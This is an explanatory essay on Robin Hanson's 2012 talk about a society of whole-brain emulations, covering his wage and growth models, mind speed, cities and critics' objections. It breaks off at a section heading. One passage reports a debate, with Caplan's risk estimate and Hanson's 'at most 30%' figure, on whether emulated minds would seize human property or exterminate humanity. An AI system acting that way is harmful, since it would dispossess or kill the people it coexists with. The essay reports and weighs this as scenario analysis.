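# Robin Hanson's 2012 talk "Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds"

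## The talk and its assumptions

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in October 2012. It is about the society that would follow if engineers could copy individual human brains into software and put the copies to work. Such a copy is usually called a whole-brain emulation, or "em"; an older word is "upload". Hanson assumes without argument that emulations exist, and asks what standard economics predicts about wages, growth, firms, cities, inequality and law.

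The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, ran the Summit as a yearly conference on science, technology and the future. More than 600 people came to the Masonic Center on 13 and 14 October, according to MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012). Hanson probably spoke on the second day, because the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose talk *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* came near the end of the programme, mentioned Hanson's talk from earlier that day. MIRI's archive page, *Singularity Summit*, lists an audio file and a transcript that includes the exchanges with five audience members. A video went up on Fora.tv.

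Much of the argument already appears in Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, in which uploads copy themselves until wages collapse. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* works out the same scenario at far greater length and changes some of the numbers.

### From brain to software

An emulation in Hanson's sense needs three technologies: fast, highly parallel computers, brain scans detailed enough to capture both structure and chemistry, and models of every type of brain cell. Each model must show how the cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how its internal state changes in the process. With these technologies, engineers would scan a particular brain, fit the right model to each cell and copy the original's wiring. The resulting emulation should respond to any input as that brain would have. You could talk with it or offer it a job, which it might take if the offer was good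 enough.

Emulating a brain does not require understanding how it thinks. The 1994 essay compares the procedure to porting software, since a programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works, as long as she knows the language it is written in. For brains, the "language" is the behaviour of cells and synapses. Hanson expected a usable model at that level because physics and biochemistry are local and finite, and because brain states survive small disturbances, so modest errors in the parts should not ruin the whole. He granted that the model might be hard to find and that a nearly correct one could still fail badly, as with a copy that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, which would probably go mad.

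In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulation from emulation, a distinction Hanson leaves implicit. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may write just like the diarist but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Hanson's definition in the talk mentions only matching inputs and outputs, so a perfect mimic would seem to qualify. His ems are emulations in the stricter sense because they are constructed cell by cell.

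Ordinary artificial intelligence is written by hand or trained on data, not copied from a particular brain. Hanson uses the word "robot" broadly, to mean any factory-made machine with digital, copyable contents that can replace people in most of their work. An emulation is a robot in this sense, and an ordinary AI would be too if it were capable enough.

### What Hanson sets aside

People had argued for decades about whether an upload would really be you, whether it would be conscious, and whether and when anyone could make one. Hanson lists these debates in his opening minutes and declines to join any of them. He also claims no originality. He plans to apply textbook social science to a strange case in as much detail as he can.

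The economist Bryan Caplan later objected, at Econlib (2016), that Hanson only pretends to set aside the philosophy of mind. Caplan argued that a real agnostic would have given half the book to the lives of biological humans, who get very little space in it. Hanson called this a complaint about language and emphasis. He seems to be right about most of the economics, since a machine that acts like a skilled worker competes with skilled workers whether or not it feels anything. But the talk goes beyond economics when Hanson tells the audience that they needn't "feel too sorry" for the emulations, whose leisure would mostly pass in comfortable virtual reality. That remark only makes sense if the emulations can feel.

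Hanson's reference case is a competitive market with little regulation, though he doesn't forecast that governments will keep out or that power will stay dispersed. He holds that economists predict best where supply and demand determine outcomes, and that anyone who wants to judge a regulation first needs to know what would happen without it. That is a good reason to start there, but it makes the later results depend on a condition he had doubted in 1994, when he expected voters to react badly to "machine-people" and thought some governments might ban uploading or restrict copying. He also skips the transition and describes a world in which people have got over the surprise.

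Hanson's most important assumption is that emulations are black boxes in the era he describes. People can run a whole mind, but they cannot cut out the musical part and use it to write songs, combine pieces of two people, or merge two copies that have diverged. This follows naturally from the porting idea, because people who have copied a brain without understanding it would not know how to separate or combine its parts.

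The first questioner at the Summit pressed Hanson on this point, asking whether technology would fuse everyone into one great individual, like bees in a hive. Hanson replied that humans are already a remarkably social species and that emulations would remain so. He placed minds that people could break apart and rearrange in a later era, when it would be hard to say what an individual was, and said, "Yes, probably something like that will happen eventually, but not yet."

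By 2016 Hanson had slightly relaxed the assumption that emulated minds are black boxes. *The Age of Em* allows a limited set of "tweaks" to them, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, thought that even a few could change Hanson's scenario substantially. An employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected brain regions with no body to harm, or take control of a worker's reward centres, and produce something that thinks only about the task. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits are more useful than they look. Workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses. A commenter under that post raised what may be a more difficult objection, that if a modified em did the same job on 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an entire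 industry. Hanson gives decent reasons to think that firms would not reduce minds to the bare minimum, but weaker reasons to think that they would leave them unmodified, since the competition that drives the rest of his analysis would strongly reward any improvement.

### Three layers of conclusions

Hanson sorts his predictions by how much he has to assume to make them. For some, he assumes only that the future will be large and rich. Technology would be better, including the technology of running organisations, so organisations would be bigger. There would be more contracts, more specialised jobs and products, more genres of art with better work in each, and a wider gap between the largest and smallest of most things.

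Other predictions apply to robots in general, in Hanson's broad sense of the word, and not only to emulations. A robot can last as long as somebody pays for its upkeep, like a house or a car. It can move to another body over a communication line. It does not need nature to survive, so it has less interest in preserving nature. Most importantly, a robot can be trained once and copied any number of times, which leads Hanson to predict a population explosion, very fast growth and a fall in wages.

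The rest of the talk, which is most of it, depends on the minds being emulations, because emulations have human psychology. They remember having been human, and they gossip, argue and fall in love, so Hanson can apply what social scientists know about people to questions about teams, friendship, status and retirement.

Readers who think brain emulation is a fantasy can still take the talk's argument about robots seriously, provided some other machine can do most human jobs. But the details about how emulated workers live depend on brain emulation itself.

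### Whether emulations would come first

The talk's detailed picture can describe the next era only if emulations arrive before other AI can do the same work, and stay useful for a while afterwards. Hanson argued in 1994 that emulations could come first because minds are hard to design. Brains are among the most complicated things we know, so writing an equally capable mind from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks there is. Hardware keeps improving in the meantime, so computers as powerful as a brain could exist long before anyone knows how to program them to think like one. If neuroscientists had by then learned to model the brain's small parts, copying a brain would be the quicker way to use those computers. Hanson made this argument under the heading "If A.I. Is Hard". In a footnote, he called the premise his impression from nine years of AI research and added that many AI researchers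 disagreed.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities. He based this on conversations with experienced AI researchers, whom he asked how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. According to Alexander, they typically answered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

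Some readers granted that emulations might come first but expected armies of fast emulated researchers to build ordinary AI within hours. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that if ordinary AI needs three centuries of progress at today's rate, with the world economy doubling about every fifteen years, it needs twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten remain. An emulation economy that doubled every month would complete those in ten months, but its typical inhabitants would run so much faster than humans that they would live through at least ten centuries. He added that a mind running a million times faster costs at least a million times more, and that fast emulated researchers would also speed up most other fields. Where economists have measured it, progress seems to grow with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers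 produce only twice the results.

The reply is good as far as it goes, but it depends on ordinary AI having covered half the distance when the first emulation starts running. If ordinary AI had covered 90% by then, two doublings would remain, and the age of em would last two months by the human calendar.

Alexander disputed the assumption that emulation would come before other human-level AI. He said that surveys of AI researchers gave typical estimates of under fifty years to human-level AI, but Hanson preferred his own informal conversations, and that Hanson's date for emulation, roughly a century off, rested on a few hopeful futurists and no poll of neuroscientists. The conversations have some merit because, as the blog Bayesian Investor notes, Hanson wanted an outside view, and experts may well judge past progress in their own field better than they predict its future. Alexander also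 argued from history that engineers have generally built machines that do what an animal does well before they could copy the animal. Cars do not run on artificial muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* suggests that the same might hold for minds, because research on parts of the brain is likely to yield ideas for designing AI long before it yields a faithful copy of anyone. Hanson doubts that these ideas would help much, because reading another programmer's tangled code teaches you little about writing your own. This is probably the main disagreement, and the less people need to understand a brain in order to port it, the more plausible Hanson's order of events becomes.

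Vinge had a different order in mind, with AI coming before uploads. Asked about uploads at the Summit, he said that a good enough brain scan depended on breakthroughs "really radically different from anything that we can point our finger at". An AI that could pass a very demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, seemed more achievable to him. He said it would then be "quite a tractable problem" to fool such an AI into believing that it was somebody's upload, and that with enough biographical detail it would convince a lot of people too. He thought that something like Hanson's society might then come about anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues would call these AIs simulations, similar to the diary model. How much of Hanson's third layer applied to them would depend on how well the imitation held up in situations that the biography did not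 cover.

Thirteen years after the talk, the three technologies on Hanson's list had advanced very unevenly, with computers furthest along. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that research groups had run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, though with much simplified neurons. They also reported that the bottleneck had moved from processing power to memory and the links between chips.

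Researchers had produced several complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit-fly brains, and diagrams of whole larval zebrafish brains were close to completion. The cost per reconstructed neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for the zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. The University of Warwick describes a full map of a human brain's synapses as far beyond what is now technically and economically feasible.

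Cell models look like the weakest of the three. Hanson's recipe requires a scan to reveal how each cell behaves, but inferring function from structure is still an unsolved problem. Wiring diagrams mostly lack the molecular information that sets the strength of a synapse. Researchers also cannot get the missing information by recording a living brain, because no method yet captures every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain. They do not agree on which biological details an emulation has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute, a brain-research centre with a scientist among the contributors, nonetheless expects human brain emulation to happen eventually, likely in a few decades.

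That lopsidedness affects what kind of transition to expect under Hanson's own scheme. *The Age of Em* classifies transitions by which technology arrives last. If computers arrive last, everyone sees the change coming and many can take part. If cell models arrive last, the change is narrow and unexpected, since scans and hardware would already be available.

Meanwhile, AI that doesn't copy a brain has advanced much faster than Hanson's conversations suggested. Systems built on large language models already do long stretches of skilled technical and office work by themselves, while researchers have yet to validate an emulation of a worm. "Less than halfway" now looks like a poor guess, unless today's systems are much further from human ability than their work implies. According to AISafety.info, most researchers expect the first human-level AI to come from something other than emulation, and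 many expect it before 2050 or even 2030. According to the same page, Hanson still thought in 2024 that ems would arrive before other AI that was both general and cheap. He was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk called *The Age of EM* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

### The record of detailed forecasts

Hanson thinks it is possible to predict something about the world emulations would make if they came first. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes from the book, he argues that forecasters have done better than their reputation. An evaluation of about a thousand published technology forecasts found them significantly more accurate than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, from 1967, got about 80% of its predictions about computing and communications right and half of those about other technology. Hanson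 also worked on Xanadu, an early hypertext project whose members foresaw a good deal of the World Wide Web.

Alexander was not persuaded. Most of these cases looked only ten to thirty years ahead and concerned single technologies or simple quantities, whereas Hanson describes a whole society, including its swear words. The only precedent of similar ambition was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins about life a century later. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted that pictures would be sent instantly across the world, but he also predicted the end of all insects and an alphabet without C, X or Q. He based the alphabet prediction on the theory that society would discard whatever was inefficient, which is uncomfortably close to how Hanson reasons about competition.

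Hanson expected his analysis to be usefully right about at least 30% of futures in which his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% of futures overall. Taken at face value, these figures imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold, but both are lower bounds, so the estimate is rough. In his reply to Alexander, he claimed expertise on what cheap emulations would lead to, and less on how likely they were. He did not come back to Watkins.

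## Copying, wages and economic growth

### How copying lowers wages

Each human worker takes a childhood and several more years to train, whereas a firm that trains one robot, in Hanson's broad sense of the word, can make a million copies that start work at once. Hanson told the Summit that because such machines would be cheap to rent and do what people do, nobody would pay more for a human, and human wages would have to fall to "the cost of the competing machines". He called this a very robust prediction and said that only draconian worldwide intervention could prevent the fall.

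The talk covers this in a few sentences, and the steps are easier to follow in Hanson's 1994 essay. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her possessions, spouse or job, but it could earn a lawyer's wage, and if that wage paid for a life worth living, she might well agree. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own brain and body, as long as the wage left enough for such a life after repayments. So while lawyers earn more than this minimum, another copy is worth making, and each new copy lowers the wage a little.

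Most uploads might refuse such an offer, but a few willing ones would be enough, because each can supply any number of copies. Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages up. Pay for contract lawyers would drop to about the lowest wage that any capable upload would accept. The total number of lawyers would rise, but many other lawyers would lose their work, and a large fraction of those still working would be copies of the same woman.

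The footnote matters because a family of copies could behave like a software company. Hanson noted in the essay that some families might decide centrally how many copies to make, and charge well above the cost of a copy to recover their training costs. He allowed for this in a later interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, where he said that competition would push an em's pay down until it covered only the hardware's rent and running costs, that copy's share of the training bill, and whatever else was needed to have two productive ems competing for the same kind of work. Suppose that training an excellent tax lawyer costs $10 million. Spread over a million copies, that adds $10 to what each must earn over its career, so nearly all of the wage covers hardware. Spread over a hundred copies, it adds $100,000, so ems in rare specialities could earn a good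 deal more than their upkeep.

In the transcript of the talk, Hanson says that wages fall but does not mention subsistence. The phrase "near subsistence" comes from his other accounts, including the io9 interview, the book and an interview on The Jim Rutt Show. The difference between falling wages and near-subsistence wages is small for an em, whose upkeep is mostly hardware and energy, but large for a human, because a wage that keeps a computer running may not buy food.

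Hanson expected these changes to take time. In 1994 he thought that uploads with clumsy bodies would displace programmers well before janitors, and that newcomers would need time to learn each job from the people already doing it. He told io9 that minimum-wage laws could keep wages up, but that places that enforced them would lose business to places that didn't. The larger the gap between the legal wage and the market wage, the more eager employers would be to run hidden copies.

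### A growth model with numbers

Growth speeds up for the same reason that wages fall. Factories can make machines quickly today, but the supply of people grows slowly, and a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500. If factories could make workers too, that limit would disappear. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson added that the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so a workforce made of computers would get cheaper at that faster rate. He also argued that a bigger, faster economy would bring computers more funding and more users, which should make them improve even faster.

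He had already put numbers on the first two reasons in a model that he wrote up in 1998. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, started from a textbook production function,

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, for instance, 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. Machine intelligence enters through L, which becomes human labour plus the labour of machines that can stand in for humans. At first such machines cost too much and nobody buys any. Investors start buying them when the rental cost of a machine has fallen to the wage of the human it replaces.

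Steady growth in this model runs at the rate

g = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population and c the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology growing at 1% a year, population at 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. The top of the fraction is then 1 + 0.375 + 0.69, or about 2.07, and the bottom is 0.48. Growth comes to 4.3% a year and output doubles every 16 years, roughly as in the real world.

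Once machines can do human jobs, investors can buy labour at computer prices. Labour's exponent is added to that of computers, so γ becomes 0.27 and the population term drops out. The numerator rises to 10.4 and the denominator falls to 0.23, which gives growth of 45% a year and a doubling time of 18 months. The 45% is an instantaneous rate, which compounds to 57% over a full year. Most of the jump comes from the numerator, because the rapid fall in computer prices now applies to 27% of production instead of 2%. The rest comes from the denominator, because the slowly growing supply of people no longer limits growth.

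The result is sensitive to the exponents. If they are all 20% larger, and technology grows more slowly to keep today's growth rate the same, the new doubling time drops below six months.

Investors buy a computer only if it will earn enough to cover both the interest and the fall in its price. With prices halving every two years, a machine has to earn about 35% of its price each year on top of interest. When machines and humans do the same jobs, the wage equals what a machine earns, and if interest rates stay constant, those earnings fall at the same rate as computer prices. Wages therefore halve every two years, while output doubles every 18 months. Over ten years, output grows about 90-fold, wages fall to one thirty-second of their starting level, and the labour force, nearly all of it machines, grows almost 2,900-fold.

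The last questioner at the Summit asked whether falling wages and rising inequality could be consistent with very high growth. Hanson replied that they were, because the number of workers would grow much faster than wages fell. If the population stayed the same while wages dropped, the economy would be getting poorer. The machine workers in the model can still afford to run, because their wage always just covers the rent on their hardware, but humans who have only their labour to sell lose out.

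Another questioner pointed out that if computing keeps getting cheaper, you could wait a year and get two copies of yourself for the price of one. Hanson replied that a unit of computation might well become a currency. He added that computers improve partly because of how many people make and use them, so they should improve faster in a faster economy, and said he was counting on this. He didn't discuss the choice between buying and waiting, which the model accounts for with its 35% figure.

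The main version of the 1998 model leaves out this feedback, which is one reason he called it conservative. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, shifting a little of the labour exponent from humans to machines, so that the human share falls from 0.25 to 0.241, cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates without end. Computers have almost certainly taken over more of the world's work than that since 1998 without any such acceleration, so this version is hard to take literally.

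Human wages need not fall even if machines become very capable. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pictured jobs as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. Machines do the jobs that are under water, and workers still on dry land gain because work done well by machines makes the remaining human work more valuable. The mass-produced car ruined stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Wages collapse if the sea reaches a wide plateau, where many jobs lie at nearly the same height. Hanson expected this to happen with emulations because they would be about as good as people at most things. In one version of the model, machines' share of all jobs rises from a quarter to three-quarters in about four years.

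Humans might always keep some jobs, since rich people may want a real human to serve or entertain them. If such jobs keep even a fifth of labour's original exponent, human wages rise along with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. This seems a bigger exception than Hanson suggests in the talk, where wages simply fall.

### Doubling every month

The monthly or weekly doubling that Hanson mentioned at the Summit comes from economic history; none of these calculations produces it. By the estimates he used in IEEE Spectrum, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years in the hunting era, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. World output now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming population did. If the next era brings a jump of similar size, he wrote, the economy would soon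 double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

The division doesn't come out that way. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks.

The paper behind the article offers a likely explanation. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to two million years of world output. In a version revised in 2000, he preferred a fit in which the industrial era had not yet reached full speed. The era's underlying doubling time in that fit was 6.3 years, and the 15 years that economists observed reflected a long, slow changeover from farming. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives five and a half weeks and a little over one week, close to the published range. The paper's own figures for the next era were 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson doesn't say that he got the magazine's range this way.

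If so, the faster figures depend on a curve that has since predicted growth poorly. Its formula implies that world output should have doubled in about thirteen years early this century. According to Open Philanthropy, doubling took nineteen years, from 2000 to 2019. The curve had already done badly in Hanson's own test. When he fitted it only to data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. A simpler curve that he liked less predicted 35-fold growth.

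Hanson also had little historical data. He had two population estimates, drawn from genetics and fossils, for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and only two jumps between human economies to extrapolate from, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an era. His forecasts have varied as a result. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. His Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Again*, written after ChatGPT appeared, described an economy that might double "every few months or faster", which matches 15 years divided by 60, or three months.

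*The Age of Em* settles on a doubling time of one month and offers a second argument for it, which Caplan quotes on Econlib. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times longer, in five weeks. Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He thought there would be hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules and scarce raw materials, and that if ems were bad at even one crucial task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

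In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that one could have said the same before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles first might quickly dominate the world, which is a strong reason to clear them. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming bottlenecks faster and faster, since bigger and quicker changes run into more obstacles. He gave the forecast odds of one in a million, even if ems arrived, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would side with him. In a comment on another of Caplan's Econlib posts, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year.

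Caplan's odds look far too confident for a question on which nobody has relevant data, but he has found a real gap in Hanson's argument. The production function in Hanson's model lets plenty of one input make up for a shortage of another, so a scarce resource slows growth but never stops it. If an em economy needed power plants, mines and chip factories in fairly fixed proportions, it could grow only as fast as the slowest-growing of them. The printer example omits this limit because it leaves out the plastic, metal and electricity.

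A man in the Summit audience worried that such growth would rip society apart before anyone could react. Hanson replied that a farmer used to an economy that doubled every thousand years might have said the same about ours. He added that people have become good at keeping growth out of sight, so the world doesn't feel twice as good as it did 15 years ago. If people can't handle some changes, he said, that limits how fast the economy can grow, and he would have to predict slower growth. This is a fair point about the speed of growth, but the man had also asked about sudden, unforeseen shocks, and an economy can grow dangerously fast before anything slows it down.

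### Humans as retirees

In Hanson's scenario, people can no longer live on their wages, but they own everything at the start. He told the Summit that if the economy doubles every week, investment portfolios do too, so people need little initial wealth to become comfortable. Even with monthly doubling, $1,000 invested at the start would be worth about $4 million after a year.

It is less clear how much food or housing that would buy. When a commenter on Econlib asked what the ems would produce so much of, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what they need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Land and crops wouldn't double every month. Still, humans need very little compared with what such an economy would produce, so a modest share ought to be enough.

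People who own nothing would fare worse. Hanson told io9 that they might or might not get charity from other humans, and that ems' charity might be a chance to become ems. In 1994 he had advised readers to spread their assets, save more and look for ways to trade part of their future wages for shares. He also thought politicians should tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than ban copying. He admitted that, measured per copy, this would tax the poor to compensate the relatively rich.

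Hanson suggested that ems might let humans keep their wealth, much as people today let retirees keep theirs. "We could kill them all and take their stuff, but we don't," he said, partly because doing so would threaten the institutions that everybody else relies on. In the 1994 essay he made the same point about short people, who don't kill tall people because they would have to wonder which group was next. He also noted there that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended letting uploads live, work, lend and trade with everyone else.

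Hanson conceded in the book that the comparison has a weakness, because workers today expect to become retirees but no em expects to become human. He thought retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways, so working ems would have their own reasons to protect property.

Caplan argued that because ems live through millennia in one human year, even a 0.5% chance that each generation of them would seize human property adds up to a risk of around 40% per human year. That figure requires about a hundred generations. For ems running a thousand times faster than humans, the typical speed Hanson gave io9, a year holds only forty generations of 25 years, and the risk is about 18%, which is still far too high. The calculation also gives every generation the same risk, although a legal system that has lasted fifty generations may be safer than a new one.

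Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the age of em, which might last only a year or two. Caplan asked whether his own argument was wrong, and if so why, and Hanson seems to have more or less accepted it. After the two debated in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson clarified in a comment on the post that he had meant "at most" 30%. Even so, the figure contrasts sharply with the talk's picture of a comfortable retirement. Caplan did not expect ems to turn on humans, because he thought people would choose docile workers to copy.

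Viewers who discussed the recording online in 2012 had raised much the same worry. One compared leaving money with the ems for a few months to investing it in antiquity and hoping to collect today. Another replied that Benjamin Franklin left money in 1790 that paid out two centuries later, and that rich ems and the ems who managed investment funds would also oppose confiscation. A third brought up the charitable endowments of the Islamic world, which owned a huge part of several economies and have mostly disappeared. Hanson answered that he was not promising that every investment would survive. Faster change makes investors face the same risks sooner.

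The best defence in that discussion was that humans might own so little of the total that robbing them would hardly raise anybody's standard of living. But this defence works only later, because Hanson expects humans to own most of the em economy at the start, when relations between humans and ems are newest. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he mentions his estimate that the human share of income would slowly fall, so by his account humans would become safer as their share shrank.

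### Later work on growth

Economists and AI researchers have since returned to the question without assuming emulations. Coefficient Giving's 2021 report *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and finds that a wide range of growth models predict it if capital can substitute for labour. The report argues that before about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI systems that could do both production and research would restore the loop, because more output could then produce more machines rather than more people. This argument is closer to what Hanson told his questioner about computers than to his 1998 model, in which technology improves at a fixed rate however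 large the economy gets.

More recent writing often starts from what AI can already do. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. It assumes six months for simplicity, so the length quadruples every year. METR noted that the doubling time may have shortened, to as little as three months if only models after 2024 are counted. In Hanson's landscape of jobs, the water that marks what machines can do is rising very quickly. Where machines can do a whole job, his wage argument applies even if no one has ever scanned a brain, and pay for that job should fall with the cost of computing. His growth argument also requires machines to build the factories and power plants that the next machines need.

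## Mind speed, organisations and cities

A firm that employs an emulation can choose how fast to run it. Hanson told the Summit that running costs should rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. An hour of an emulation's experience would then cost about the same at any speed. Speed therefore adds little to economic growth in his scenario, since one mind at speed 16 does about as much thinking as sixteen minds at speed 1, for about the same cost.

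### What speed costs

In the talk, Hanson treats it as a reasonable assumption that an emulation's cost is proportional to its speed, and doesn't argue for it. His argument in *The Age of Em* is that brains are highly parallel, with billions of slow cells working at once. Suppose each processor in an emulation simulates 1,000 cells in turn. Twice as many processors, with 500 cells each, would finish each step in half the time, so doubling the hardware would double the speed. Once every cell has its own processor, more speed requires faster circuits, and chips generally use more energy per operation when they run faster.

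*Scales*, a chapter of the book, gives two estimates of how fast an emulation could run cheaply. The first is based on signal delay. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. If signal delay sets the limit, an emulation could run between one million and 300 million times faster than a brain of the same size. The second is based on computing time. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

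Hanson concludes that a speedup of at least a million is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough. The talk's figure of ten million is more optimistic, since the same program would have to finish in about 1,300 cycles. The signal estimate also assumes an emulation no bigger than a brain, but adding processors makes the hardware bigger unless the parts shrink too.

### Bodies and meetings

Hanson considers how mind speed would affect bodies and meetings, using classes of emulations that are each sixteen times faster than the one below. Human reactions take about a tenth of a second at best, and body parts don't move back and forth much more than ten times a second. Shorter limbs can move proportionally faster, so a body one-sixteenth as tall would feel natural to a mind running at sixteen times human speed.

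Emulations can meet in virtual reality while their hardware stays where it is, as long as the signals between them arrive too quickly for anyone to notice a delay. Hanson gives the greatest distances without showing how he got them. They can be reconstructed by assuming that a signal travels there and back at the speed of light within a tenth of a subjective second:

distance = (300,000 km/s × 0.1 s) / (2 × speed) = 15,000 km / speed

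| Mind speed | Clock time of a subjective year | Height of a matching body | Greatest meeting distance (reconstructed) | Distance given in the talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1.7 m | 15,000 km | the whole Earth |
| 16 | 23 days | 11 cm | 940 km | 1,000 km |
| 256 | 34 hours | 7 mm | 59 km | 60 km |
| about 16 million | 2 seconds | 0.0001 mm | 0.9 m | 1 m |

The match is close. In the book, Hanson says that signal delays should be shorter than reaction times, and that ems running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 km of each other, which is exactly the distance the formula gives. At human speed, the formula gives a distance a little short of the far side of the Earth, which is 20,000 km away over the surface. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, so real distances would be about a third shorter.

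The last row is mostly a curiosity. Its speed exceeds ten million, the highest speed for which Hanson assumed proportional costs, and its matching body would be about the size of a virus.

The distances also depend heavily on how much delay people will tolerate. Hanson's blog post *Henson On Ems* discusses a scenario by the futurist Keith Henson in which about 30 million ems run a million times faster than humans and live in an ocean-cooled sphere 300 metres in radius. Henson allowed two subjective seconds of delay. Hanson's limit of a tenth of a second would shrink the radius to 15 metres. A two-second delay would be frustrating in an argument but acceptable for exchanging messages, so the table is best read as a limit on natural conversation.

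In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined an upload about 7 mm tall, running some 260 times faster than a human, whose brain fitted inside its head and used 16 watts. That heat would have to escape through about a quarter of a square centimetre of skin, and he suggested that such uploads would glow like Tinkerbell or live underwater to keep cool. Gravity would seem weaker to them, and they would need higher-pitched voices. The brain could instead sit in a building and operate the body remotely, if communication was cheap enough and the body was close enough for the delay not to matter.

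### Cities with fast centres

Congestion limits the size of human cities, because travelling to and from the centre takes time and money. Emulations in virtual offices would avoid most of that travel, so their cities could grow much larger. But faster minds must keep their hardware closer together to talk to each other. Hanson therefore expects concentric rings, with the fastest minds in the middle and slower ones further out. Space near the middle would be expensive, and a fast mind would have to pay for it on top of its hardware.

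Talking distance shrinks quickly with speed. A mind that runs 16 times faster can talk with others in only 1/4,096 of the volume. Neighbours running at the same speed also need about 16 times the hardware each, so roughly 65,000 times fewer of them fit within range. If the hardware for one mind at human speed filled a cubic centimetre, a mind at speed 16 million would fill 16 cubic metres, nearly four times the space within a metre of its centre. Hanson called a metre "a very small distance to cram hardware into".

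In the book, city centres still host faster ems, along with those whose tasks depend on many others, but the very fastest are often on the outskirts. Presumably a mind that can converse only with others on its own rack of machines gains little from being in the centre. Hanson also suggests that cities may separate into regions for different speeds. Cooling pipes would take up about half of a city's volume, and some of the hardware might be nearly as hot as boiling water.

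Transporting objects would seem very slow to fast ems. If a van took 15 minutes to cross 15 km of city, an em at speed 1,000 would wait more than ten subjective days for it. Hanson therefore expects ems to make most things locally and to have very little interest in space travel.

### Who runs fast

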